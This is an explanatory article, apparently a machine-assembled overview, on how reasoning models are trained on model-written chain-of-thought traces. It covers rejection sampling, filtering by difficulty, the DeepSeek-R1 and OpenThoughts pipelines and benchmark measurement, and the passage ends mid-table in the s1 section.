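# Synthetic long chain-of-thought data: how reasoning traces are sampled, searched for and filtered to train reasoning models

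## What reasoning traces are and how models are trained on them

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, often at great length, before it gives an answer. OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) are early examples. Many reasoning models learned to work this way by training on examples written mostly by other models, or by the same model at an earlier stage of its training, rather than by people. These model-written examples are called synthetic long chain-of-thought data.

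A small problem shows what it looks like. A straight fence is 60 metres long, with a post at each end and a post every 5 metres between them. How many posts does it have? A model could respond with any of these:

- A bare answer: "13."
- A short worked solution: "60 ÷ 5 = 12 gaps. With a post at both ends there is one more post than there are gaps, so there are 13 posts."
- A long trace: "60 divided by 5 is 12, so there are 12 posts. Wait, let me try that on a shorter fence. A 10-metre fence has posts at 0, 5 and 10, which makes 3, but 10 divided by 5 is 2. So I was counting gaps. The long fence has 12 gaps and therefore 13 posts. The answer is 13."

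All three end at the same number, but only the long trace contains a false claim, a test that exposes it and a repair.

A reasoning trace is the full text a model writes while working on a problem, including the final answer. Special markers usually separate the working from the answer (*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, 2025). *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Yeo, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term "long chain of thought" for lengthy traces in which the model also tries several approaches, goes back when one fails, and finds and corrects its own mistakes. The survey *Towards Reasoning Era* (2025) similarly distinguishes long chains, which can have far more steps and revisit any of them, from short chains, which move from one step to the next without going back.

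Real traces are much longer than the one about the fence. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared three sets of mathematical solutions. Ordinary worked solutions averaged 426 tokens. Solutions written by the small model Qwen3-4B averaged 1,337 tokens with its thinking mode off and 9,062 with it on. The thinking-mode solutions were also full of words like "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively". The technical report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, includes a trace in which the model is partway through solving an equation with nested square roots when it writes "Wait, wait. Wait." and starts again from the original equation.

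### Collect, generate, filter, fine-tune

Most synthetic reasoning data comes from a four-stage loop. A developer collects problems, has a model generate traces for them, filters the traces, and fine-tunes a model on those that remain. The fine-tuned model can then generate the next batch of traces, though many projects stop after one round.

*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) describes an open academic project of the same name that went through the stages in this order for one of its early datasets. The finished set holds 114,000 questions, including 89,000 in mathematics and 20,000 in programming. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the responses. Software compared the mathematical answers with reference answers, ran the programs against unit tests (small automatic checks of a program's output), and discarded the traces that failed. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on this set solved 25.3%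 of the problems in a 2025 mathematics competition. Two datasets later, the project had better question sources, a different model writing the traces and 1.2 million examples, and its 7-billion-parameter model solved 53.3% of the same problems.

A verifier is any procedure that accepts, rejects or scores a trace. Answer matching and unit tests are outcome checks, which look only at the final answer or the finished program. Developers often sample several traces per problem and keep the ones a verifier accepts, a practice known as rejection sampling. For example, *SearchArt* (2026), a project on agents that search the web, had several large Qwen models make repeated attempts at each question and kept the attempts whose final answer another model judged correct. It then discarded attempts with fewer than 3 or more than 100 turns, attempts in which over 20% of the tool calls failed, replies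 in the wrong language, and repetitive reasoning.

### The fine-tuning loss

The last stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training in which a model learns to predict given texts token by token. For a problem $x$ and a trace with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_N$, the final answer included, training lowers the quantity

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{N} -\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

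averaged over all the traces in the dataset. Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next, after reading the problem and the trace up to that point. A token that the model expected with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum. One that it expected with probability 0.01 adds 4.6.

Training therefore adjusts the model most on tokens to which it gave low probability. Yu and colleagues point out that long traces have more of these tokens, because going back and trying another approach are hard to predict from the preceding text. The "Wait" in the fence trace is one example. It follows a confident and complete-looking answer, where a model trained only on short solutions would probably have stopped.

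The formula has no term for correctness. It gives the tokens in the mistaken "so there are 12 posts" the same weight as those in the correction, "therefore 13 posts", so the model learns to write both. Only the filter selects for correctness, and it keeps or rejects whole traces. With an outcome check, that decision depends only on the few tokens of the answer. The rest of a kept trace, perhaps 9,000 tokens, goes into training unchecked, including detours, errors that didn't affect the answer, and habits of phrasing.

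A model trained on these traces can pick up such habits. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) shows a passage from its training data in which a version of DeepSeek-R1 keeps branching into new approaches, alongside a passage from a smaller model trained on that data, which branches in the same repetitive way. Two chosen passages are only an illustration, but the loss would lead one to expect this result. Long traces also pose a practical problem, because training software commonly cuts them off at 16,000 or 32,000 tokens, according to *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026). A trace cut short this way has lost its ending and probably its answer.

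### Teachers, students and rewards

In distillation, one model, the teacher, writes the traces and another, the student, trains on them. The teacher is usually larger or already a reasoning model. *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022) did this with short chains of thought before reasoning models existed, and DeepSeek released a family of small distilled models alongside R1. In self-training, a model trains on a selection of its own outputs. This requires no stronger model, and the training text is close to what the model already writes. But the model must already solve a problem at least occasionally, or no traces for it will pass the filter.

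Distillation and self-training, as described here, both train a model to imitate example traces. In reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward, the model instead attempts a problem many times, and a program scores each attempt. The update makes high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, so the model also learns from its failures. DeepSeek trained a precursor of R1 by this method alone, with no example traces. Many developers now start with imitation and continue with reinforcement learning.

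### Why people do not write the traces

Models could instead be trained on human reasoning, but little of it is written down. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band and colleagues, 2025) describes web text as the compressed product of a thought process that mostly goes unrecorded. A textbook, for example, gives a proof but leaves out the failed attempts. People can be paid to write out their reasoning, but *Quiet-STaR* (2024) points out that this is expensive and hard to scale, and that it offers no clear way to reach problems the annotators cannot solve.

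For *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) asked volunteers, all former competitive problem solvers, to write out solutions to 50 problems with their thinking in full. The volunteers revised the set three times, first adding marked changes of direction, then adding simple special cases, and finally putting the steps in the order in which a solver might discover them. The researchers also collected 50 traces of similar length on the same problems from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, and fine-tuned the same 32-billion-parameter student model on each set. On 256 competition problems, the student averaged 19.3% correct when trained on QwQ's traces and between 3.9% and 5.5% when trained on the human solutions, depending on the version.

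Machine-written traces did not always work well either. Nearly 5,000 solutions from an ordinary model prompted to imitate exploratory thinking brought the student to only 11.5%. Du and colleagues suspect that the human set suffered from its mixture of styles, which is hard to average out over 50 examples. The experiment is small, and students with 7 and 14 billion parameters gained nothing even from the QwQ traces. A large and uniform set of human traces might do better, but model-written traces are already good and very cheap. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) found, on two tasks whose solutions follow a fixed pattern, that model-written reasoning did about as well as a human-written set ten times its size. One public dataset that Du and colleagues cite holds 3.2 million long solutions to 540,000 mathematics problems, far more than a team of volunteers could write.

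### Measuring a model that gives different answers each time

A model that samples its tokens at random may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Its pass rate on a problem is the share of its sampled attempts that are correct. Developers use it to measure both the model's ability and the problem's difficulty. Du and colleagues, for example, sampled 512 attempts at each problem and called a problem hard if fewer than 30% were correct.

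Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. The simplest way to measure it is to make k attempts and look, but the result is noisy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead make a larger number of attempts n, count the correct ones c, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over the problems. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the n are all wrong. If 2 of 8 attempts are correct, pass@1 is 0.25, which is simply the pass rate, and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 0.79. Plugging the pass rate into the familiar formula 1 − (1 − 0.25)⁴ gives 0.68, and Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased.

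The two measures can differ widely. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports a run in which the small model Qwen3-1.7B had an average pass rate of 35.4% and a pass@8 of 60% on the 30 problems of a 2025 competition. Sampling eight training traces per problem from that model would have produced at least one correct trace for 18 problems and none for the other 12.

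A handful of tests recur throughout the experiments on reasoning data:

- MATH-500 has 500 competition-style mathematics problems in five levels of difficulty. The two hardest levels contain 262 of them, by the count in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026).
- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, consists of two papers a year with 15 problems each. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, as *USA* (2026) explains, so a program can check it by exact match.
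- HMMT is the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament. Its February round supplies another 30 problems, generally harder than AIME's.
- GPQA Diamond has 198 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. On the larger set they come from, experts scored 65% and skilled non-experts with web access 34%, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026).
- LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems sorted by date, which lets evaluators pick ones newer than a model's training data.

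A year's AIME has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on small competition sets and on MATH-500, changing only the random seed. They found that single-run scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, and they recommend averaging at least ten runs. A difference of two or three points on AIME from a single run is therefore no evidence that one dataset is better than another.

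Older competitions are also less reliable as tests because their problems can end up in training data. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, found strong signs that leading models had been trained on the AIME 2024 problems. The best models now score too high for these competitions to be useful in comparing them, and Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, have replaced them in their active rankings with research mathematics. But most experiments on training data use much smaller students, and a model that solves a third of AIME problems still has plenty of room to improve.

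### What developers look for in the data

Developers generally want a set of traces to be diverse, challenging and verifiable. A diverse set covers many kinds of problem and more than one way of solving them. The problems should be challenging because a student seems to learn little from those it always solves in two lines. The answers should be verifiable so that a program can check them and filter out traces that get them wrong. These aims conflict, because hard problems yield few correct traces, and requiring a checkable answer excludes most proofs and nearly all open-ended questions.

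All three are plausible, and for some time developers relied on them without much testing. To find out which of them matters, researchers have to change one stage of the loop, keep the others fixed and train a fresh student each time. Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments this way, each using the same 7-billion-parameter student and 31,600 examples.

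## Sampling many solutions and keeping those that pass a check

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) trains a model on the traces kept by rejection sampling. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, 2026) describes RFT as widely used and cites reports on the Qwen, Kimi and GLM models.

### The procedure

Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, gives every setting for a small example that uses the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Base and 100 puzzles. Each puzzle starts with a range of whole numbers and applies a few operations, such as keeping the multiples of 7 or tripling each number. The answer is a single integer.

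1. Choose a temperature. At each step a model computes a score $z_i$ for every possible next token, and the sampler picks token $i$ with probability proportional to $\exp(z_i/T)$, where $T$ is the temperature. Near zero, the likeliest token wins almost every time. Higher values bring more variety and more mistakes. Chaudhry used 1, which leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged.
2. Sample several traces per problem. Chaudhry drew 192 for each puzzle, or 19,200 in all.
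3. Check each trace. Here a program extracted the final integer and compared it with the known answer. Traces that reached the limit of 4,352 tokens counted as wrong.
4. Remove duplicates. Chaudhry deleted only exact copies, which left 7,961 traces.
5. Fine-tune on what remains. The token that ends a text has to be part of the training target. An early version of Chaudhry's recipe left it out, and 36% of the answers to validation problems then ran on until they hit the limit.
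6. If desired, go back to step 2 and sample from the fine-tuned model.

### STaR, RFT and ReST-EM

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), short for "Self-Taught Reasoner", is an early version of this loop. It started from GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that got 36.6% of a set of five-option commonsense questions right when prompted with a few worked examples. The model wrote one trace per training question. The team kept the traces that reached the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the process until the scores stopped rising. Accuracy reached 68.8%, compared with 60.0% for the same model fine-tuned on the answers alone.

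The model couldn't learn through self-training from problems it never solved, so progress could come in stages. When the team applied the loop to addition, accuracy on numbers of a given length stayed poor until the model could add numbers one digit shorter. For questions that the model still failed, the team showed it the correct answer and asked for reasoning that led to it, which raised the commonsense score to 72.5%.

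STaR picked the most likely next token at each step, so it produced at most one trace per question in each round. Zelikman and colleagues also tried sampling at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7, and consistently got worse models. More of the sampled traces reached the right answer through bad reasoning, and the model learned that reasoning.

A year later, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) sampled successfully at a temperature of 0.7. Their paper, *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, introduced the name RFT and tested the method on grade-school word problems with Meta's LLaMA models. They first fine-tuned each model on human-written solutions, then drew 100 traces per problem. They discarded traces with a wrong answer or a calculation that failed a check in Python. From the rest, they kept one trace for each distinct list of equations, counting 3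 + 4 = 7 and 4 + 3 = 7 as different. The calculation check, along with stronger models, may explain why the higher temperature did no harm here.

| Model | Correct traces per problem | Distinct traces per problem | Accuracy after human solutions only | Accuracy after RFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 53.3 | 5.25 | 35.9% | 41.7% |
| LLaMA-13B | 62.5 | 5.26 | 43.0% | 49.1% |
| LLaMA-33B | 88.7 | 2.78 | 54.6% | 54.5% |

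The largest model produced the most correct traces but gained nothing from them, because they were mostly repeats. It still had something to learn, since it improved when Yuan and colleagues trained it on traces pooled from the smaller models. Pooling also raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 49.3%. Leaving the duplicates in gave similar accuracy but made training much longer, so the gains depended on the number of different solutions rather than the number of traces.

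*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) returned to repeated rounds of sampling and training, with Google's larger PaLM 2 models and harder problems. In each round, its version, ReST-EM, drew 32 samples for each of 7,500 competition mathematics problems, or 64 for each of 2,342 introductory programming problems, and kept at most 10 correct solutions per problem. Each round restarted training from the original model, whereas an earlier method, ReST, kept training the latest model. In a direct comparison, continuing from the latest model did noticeably worse on a programming test outside the training set.

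Repeating the process for several rounds seems to help a little. Three rounds brought the largest model to 41.9% on new mathematics problems, while a single round with three times as many samples reached 40.3%. In programming, however, the second round made the model worse, probably because it had begun to overfit a small set of problems. In Chaudhry's more recent test, three rounds on the 73 puzzles that the model sometimes solved gave 70.1% on new puzzles, compared with 66.9% for one round, but re-evaluating a model on another machine could shift its score by 2.3 points.

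Singh and colleagues also compared the model's own solutions with human ones as training data, using the roughly 5,000 mathematics problems for which they had both. With one solution per problem in each set, the model learned more from its own solutions.

### Filtering as expectation-maximisation and as a policy gradient

Singh and colleagues derive their loop from expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method for fitting a model when part of the process behind the data is hidden. Here the hidden part is the trace. Let $r(x,y)$ be 1 if trace $y$ passes the check on problem $x$, and 0 if it fails. The model's pass rate on the problem is

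$$a_\theta(x) = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y),$$

and the aim is to raise its logarithm. The sum runs over every possible trace, so nobody can compute it directly. EM works on a lower bound instead. With a 0/1 reward, the bound takes a simple form. For any distribution $q$ that gives weight only to passing traces,

$$\log a_\theta(x) \;\ge\; -\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p_\theta\big) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \log q(y \mid x)\big].$$

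KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Two steps then alternate:

- The E-step holds the model fixed at its current parameters $\theta_t$ and picks the $q$ that makes the bound as high as possible. The solution is $q(y \mid x) = p_{\theta_t}(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) / a_{\theta_t}(x)$, which is the model's own distribution with the failing traces deleted and the rest scaled up to sum to one. Sampling from the model and discarding the failures draws from exactly this distribution.
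- The M-step holds $q$ fixed and changes $\theta$ to raise $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)]$. That is ordinary fine-tuning on the traces that passed.

After the E-step the bound equals the true value, and the M-step cannot lower the bound. With unlimited samples and perfect optimisation, the average log pass rate on the training problems would therefore never fall. This guarantee does not extend to new problems, as the programming result shows.

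Zelikman and colleagues had already linked the same procedure to policy gradients, a family of reinforcement-learning methods that adjust a model in whatever direction raises its expected reward. If a correct trace earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected reward is the pass rate. Since $\nabla p = p\, \nabla \log p$, its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\, a_\theta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big].$$

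With a reward of 1 for correct traces and 0 for wrong ones, wrong traces add nothing to the policy gradient. Each correct trace adds the gradient of its log probability, which is also the gradient that fine-tuning follows. A fine-tuning step on all the correct samples is therefore a policy-gradient step if the samples come from the current model.

That condition holds only at the start. After one update, the model differs from the version that generated the saved traces, and RFT usually trains on them for hundreds or thousands of steps. If a different teacher generated the traces, the equality fails from the first step. Current reinforcement-learning methods also sample new traces throughout training and make wrong ones less likely. In Chaudhry's comparison, one of these methods beat RFT by 8 to 11 points.

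The two derivations weight problems differently. The gradient of $\log a_\theta$ is $\nabla a_\theta / a_\theta$, and dividing by the pass rate gives the same total weight to every problem the model solves at least sometimes. The policy gradient on the average pass rate doesn't include this division, so it weights each problem in proportion to how often the model solves it. Pooling all the correct traces in one dataset gives this second weighting.

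### How easy problems crowd out hard ones

Suppose a developer draws 16 samples per problem and keeps the correct ones. The chance of getting at least one correct sample is $1-(1-p)^{16}$, where $p$ is the pass rate, and the average number kept is $16p$.

| Pass rate | Chance of at least one correct trace in 16 | Average number kept | Samples needed for 10 correct traces, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
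| 0.80 | over 0.999 | 12.8 | 12.5 |
| 0.30 | 0.997 | 4.8 | 33 |
| 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.8 | 200 |
| 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 1,000 |

If half of the problems had a pass rate of 0.8 and the other half 0.05, the first half would supply 94% of the training traces. Singh's limit of 10 traces per problem reduces this imbalance but doesn't remove it. With 32 samples per problem, an easier problem would yield about 26 correct traces, of which 10 would be kept, while a harder one would yield 1.6 on average.

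Real pass rates do vary this widely. Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, drew 16 samples from a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model for each of 441 hard geometry problems, and 24.2% of the samples had the correct answer. Had every problem shared that pass rate, nearly 99% of them would have received at least one correct sample. The measured figure was 68.9%. Almost a third of the problems would have been missing from a training set built this way. (Even the correct answers say little about the reasoning behind them, since a critic model found adequate support in only 12 of the 195 such traces it examined.)

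Chaudhry measured the effect on the training data. Of the 100 puzzles, 34 counted as hard, meaning the base model solved them at most once in eight attempts. These supplied only 595 of the 7,961 kept traces (7.5%), an average of about 17 per hard puzzle, compared with 112 for each of the others. Five puzzles yielded no kept traces even after 192 attempts.

MetaMathQA, a popular public dataset, also has too few solutions to hard problems. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DART-Math*, examined the part of it that consists of sampled and filtered solutions to MATH problems. The hardest of the five difficulty levels has the most problems in the original training set, but it accounted for only 10.5% of the sampled solutions, and 51.1% of its problems had no new solution.

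### Spending more samples on hard problems

As a remedy, Tong and colleagues kept sampling each problem until it reached its quota of correct traces. One version of their dataset gives every problem a quota of 40. The other makes the quota proportional to the problem's difficulty, estimated as the share of wrong answers among a model's samples, with up to 192 traces for the hardest problems and at least one for every problem. Equal quotas restore the equal weights of exact EM described above, while proportional quotas give harder problems more weight.

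Tong and colleagues compared both proportional and equal quotas with plain rejection sampling, using the same generator and about 590,000 examples for each method. Proportional quotas raised Llama3-8B's average score on six mathematics tests from 35.2% to 39.7%, and Mistral-7B's from 34.3% to 38.8%. Equal quotas produced most of the same improvement. The two stronger students, Llama3-70B and the mathematics specialist DeepSeekMath-7B, gained only about one point. Tong and colleagues suspect that these models had already learned most of what they could from such problems in pretraining, and that new problems would have helped more than new solutions.

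Hard problems also seem to need more than one trace. Adding one correct solution for each hard problem missing from a plain dataset had little effect on MATH scores. But on small datasets with proportional quotas, guaranteeing one trace for each easy problem raised accuracy on grade-school problems by about 8 points.

The computing needed rises steeply as the pass rate falls, because the average number of samples per correct trace is one divided by the pass rate. Filling the quotas for 90% of the problems took about 5 million samples with equal quotas and more than 15 million with proportional ones. Tong and colleagues continued until over 95% of the problems had reached their quota, which took about 150 million samples and 160 days of computing on one A100, a data-centre chip. They think stopping at 85% or 90% might have worked nearly as well. Their generator was also small, and its solutions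 were limited to 2,048 tokens. Traces several times as long would need several times as much computing for the same number of samples.

A scheme that uses fewer samples is to resample only the problems that still have no correct trace. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of drawing 2 samples for every problem, then 10 for each one still unsolved, then 100 for each one that remains, so no problem uses more than 112. On average, a problem with a pass rate of 0.8 would use 2.4 samples and yield about 1.9 correct traces, while one with a pass rate of 0.05 would use about 65 and yield about 3.3.

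The evidence that this improves the student is thin. Adding the resulting traces to Liu and colleagues' other training data raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH-500 from 75.4% to 76.0% but lowered its score on AIME 2024 from 16.7% to 13.3%. They did not compare the scheme with plain rejection sampling. The same model scored 84.2% and 26.7% after training on 15,000 traces from a stronger teacher, so for this student using a better teacher mattered far more than how the samples were divided up.

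More sampling can also fail to produce anything new. Gurung and colleagues took programming problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had solved at most twice in 64 attempts, and trained the model on its own correct solutions to them. On similarly hard problems from two other benchmarks, the model's chance of solving a problem within eight attempts was 0.9% before training, 1.1% after training on the correct solutions from 4 samples per problem, and 1.8% after training on those from 64. Asking the model to list different approaches and then carry out four of them raised the figure to 7.6%. Independent samples tend to repeat the model's usual approach, so when that approach is wrong, more samples mostly produce more failures.

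Failed attempts can also be used for training. In *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026) join selected wrong attempts to a correct one, with a prompt to reflect in between. They make the combined trace longer when the teacher's errors are frequent and varied. They report better results than rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), especially on hard problems.

### DeepSeek-R1's 800,000 examples

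Much of the later work follows the pipeline that DeepSeek published for R1 in January 2025. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls it the clearest documentation of how to train a reasoning model and reports that Alibaba followed it for its larger Qwen 3 models.

In this pipeline, RFT comes between two rounds of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek first fine-tuned a base model on thousands of readable traces. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), some came from R1-Zero, the precursor trained without examples, and human annotators had corrected them. DeepSeek then ran a round of reinforcement learning and used the resulting model to generate the reasoning traces for a much larger fine-tuning set. It trained on this set for two epochs (full passes through the data) before the last round of reinforcement learning.

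For that larger set, DeepSeek sampled several responses per problem and kept only the correct ones. It checked most answers with fixed rules. Where rules weren't enough, it had another model, DeepSeek-V3, compare the response with a reference answer. DeepSeek also removed traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code, because the raw output was sometimes chaotic and hard to read. The remaining traces were therefore selected for DeepSeek's preferred style as well as for correct answers.

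The text of *DeepSeek-R1* gives round figures of 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others. Its detailed count is as follows:

| Domain | Examples | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 |
| Science and engineering | 10,124 | 4,929 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 |
| Total | 804,745 | 5,355 |

The first four rows add up to 626,933, somewhat more than 600,000, probably because the 200,000 "non-reasoning" examples include some software engineering, which the table would count as code. The rest of that group covers writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, and much of it comes from data that DeepSeek had already used to train V3. General examples are 22% of the dataset but only about 6% of its tokens, because they are much shorter. Nearly all of the reasoning examples are mathematics or code, where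 answers are easiest to check.

DeepSeek reports that the small distilled models it released alongside R1 outperform the ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same models. Distilled models can also serve as teachers. For example, the stronger teacher in Liu and colleagues' comparison was a distilled R1 model with 32 billion parameters.

Besides size, Chaudhry's 2026 set-up differs from DeepSeek's pipeline in that its traces come from a base model with no earlier reinforcement learning, its filter ignores style, and its training set contains no general examples. Chaudhry also reports how many samples each problem received and how many of the kept traces came from hard problems, which makes the set-up much easier to examine. In describing its 800,000 examples, DeepSeek gives neither the number of samples per problem nor the share that failed the check, so readers cannot tell how far the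 data leans towards easy problems.

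## Choosing hard problems and getting varied solutions

Rejection sampling starts from a list of problems already chosen. A single public source can hold millions of questions, as Guha and colleagues note, and having a reasoning model answer them all would cost too much. Developers therefore look for hard problems and a diverse dataset, but they use both "hard" and "diverse" in several senses.

### What "diverse" and "hard" can mean

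A dataset can be diverse in at least three ways:

- Its problems come from many sources, such as contest archives, forums, textbooks and exercises written by models.
- Each problem comes with many solutions.
- The solutions to a problem follow different strategies.

Many solutions to a problem can all use the same strategy. For the fence problem, ten traces that divide 60 by 5 and add one all use one strategy. A trace that lists the posts at 0, 5, 10 and so on up to 60 metres adds a second strategy.

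Difficulty also has three common measures:

- Rating: a model reads the problem and grades how hard it looks. This takes one short call and no answer key.
- Response length: a model answers the problem, and a longer answer counts as a sign of a harder problem. This needs no answer key either, but some models ramble on easy questions.
- Pass rate: a low pass rate for the student counts as a sign of a hard problem. This costs the most to measure and requires a known answer.

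Only the pass rate depends on what the student model can already do. But a problem that no model ever solves may have a wrong answer in the key rather than being hard.

### The OpenThoughts experiments on problems

Each OpenThoughts experiment varies one stage of the pipeline. Guha and colleagues fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples and average its scores on eight tests: three in mathematics, three in programming and two in science. DeepSeek-R1 generates the traces except in experiments that compare teachers. The best option at one stage becomes the starting point for the next, so the procedure can miss choices that work well only in combination.

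Among 27 sources of programming questions, the best and the worst led to average scores 17.2 points apart. Whether people or models had written the questions made no consistent difference. For example, one largely model-written source of mathematics questions led to an average of 58.8 on the mathematics tests, and a human-written one led to 58.5.

Guha and colleagues then mixed the top-ranked sources in equal parts, keeping the total at 31,600. These are the results for programming questions:

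| Sources mixed | Average on all eight tests | Average on programming tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.9 | 23.1 |
| 2 | 41.3 | 27.3 |
| 4 | 38.6 | 24.2 |
| 8 | 37.0 | 21.8 |
| 16 | 36.4 | 20.8 |

Two question sources beat sixteen by about 5 points, and a single source beat sixteen by 3.5. The pattern was similar in mathematics and science. But the sources were ranked by quality and the best were used first, so going from two to sixteen also meant adding worse ones. The experiment shows that variety doesn't make up for weaker questions. Testing whether variety helps on its own would require mixing sixteen sources of about equal quality.

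Choosing harder questions within a source helped. One filter kept the questions that GPT-4o-mini rated hardest, and another kept those that drew the longest answers from a model. In mathematics and code, the best filter raised the average score by about 4 to 6 points over choosing questions at random. Difficulty ratings worked best for code, and answer length worked best for mathematics and science. Both did better than methods used to clean pretraining data, such as the text classifier fastText.

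The last of these tests varied the number of answers per question while keeping the total at 31,600 examples. R1 answered each question 1, 4 or 16 times, so a dataset with 16 answers per question needed only about 1,975 questions. In science, Guha and colleagues tried this with three ways of removing duplicate questions, and 16 answers beat one in all three cases, by 0.2 to 1.9 points. In mathematics, 4 answers scored highest and 16 second. The team chose 16 for the final dataset because it produces more examples from a limited supply of good questions. The dataset's 1.2 million examples needed only about 75,000 questions.

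### Five hundred problems or sixteen thousand

Yu and colleagues took this trade much further. They drew sets of between 500 and 16,000 problems from DAPO-Math-17K, a public collection of mathematics problems, and sampled each set 64,000 times in total. The smallest set received 128 attempts per problem and the largest received 4. They kept the correct traces, fine-tuned four students on each set, and averaged the scores on five mathematics tests:

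| Student | Before training | 500 problems × 128 | 2,000 × 32 | 16,000 × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9% | 28.0% | 27.1% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1% | 43.8% | 44.4% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1% | 38.9% | 39.3% | 39.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5% | 29.1% | 29.1% | 28.8% |

All four students improved a lot, and the number of problems made almost no difference. In a similar sample from the same collection, 46% of the traces were correct. At that rate, there would have been about 59 training traces for each of the 500 problems and about 2 for each of the 16,000.

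A further test makes the value of hard problems less certain. Yu and colleagues collected problems that the student had solved in at least 7 of 8 attempts, 444 of them for Qwen3-8B-Base and 643 for Qwen3-14B-Base. They sampled multiple traces per problem until they had as many as in a comparison set built from 3,000 random problems. Training on the easy problems improved the students about as much as training on the random ones. Since the students could already solve the easy problems, they probably learned a way of working rather than new mathematics.

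That result seems to conflict with the gains from OpenThoughts' difficulty filters. Trace length may explain part of the difference. Yu and colleagues' teacher wrote fairly short solutions with its thinking mode off, whereas R1 writes long traces that tend to grow with the difficulty of the problem. OpenThoughts fixed the number of examples but not the number of tokens, so its harder questions probably also gave the student more text and more examples of backtracking. An experiment that varied difficulty while holding trace length fixed could separate the two effects.

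These experiments provide little evidence about skills far from the training problems. Yu and colleagues trained on competition-style mathematics and, in this comparison, tested only on mathematics. Their 500 problems were also drawn at random from a mixed collection, so they presumably still covered most of its topics. Training on 500 geometry problems might have given a very different result.

The OpenThoughts tests cover three subjects, but all of them consist of exam or contest questions with checkable answers. One of the tests that Guha and colleagues held back until the end, the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, was broader, with expert questions from many fields. Their final model scored 10.2% on it, while DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size scored 12.4%, even though their model led by 12.4 points on average over all twelve tests. The gap on Humanity's Last Exam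 is small and may be noise, but training on a dataset tuned on mathematics, code and science did not give the model its usual lead on this wider range of questions.

### The claim that a thousand examples are enough

In early 2025, two groups reported that about a thousand carefully chosen examples could turn an ordinary model into a strong reasoning model. Both used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the student.

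Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, chose their examples in four steps:

1. They collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model write a trace for each.
2. They removed failed requests and badly formatted items, which left 51,581.
3. They removed every question that either Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or the student itself answered correctly, which left 24,496.
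4. They repeatedly picked a field at random and then a question within it, favouring questions with long traces, until they had 1,000 examples from 50 fields. (They had already set aside 384 of these from sources they trusted.)

They did not require correct answers, and their grader judged only 53.6% of the traces correct. They then compared the selection with other choices from the same pool:

| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
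|---|---|---|---|
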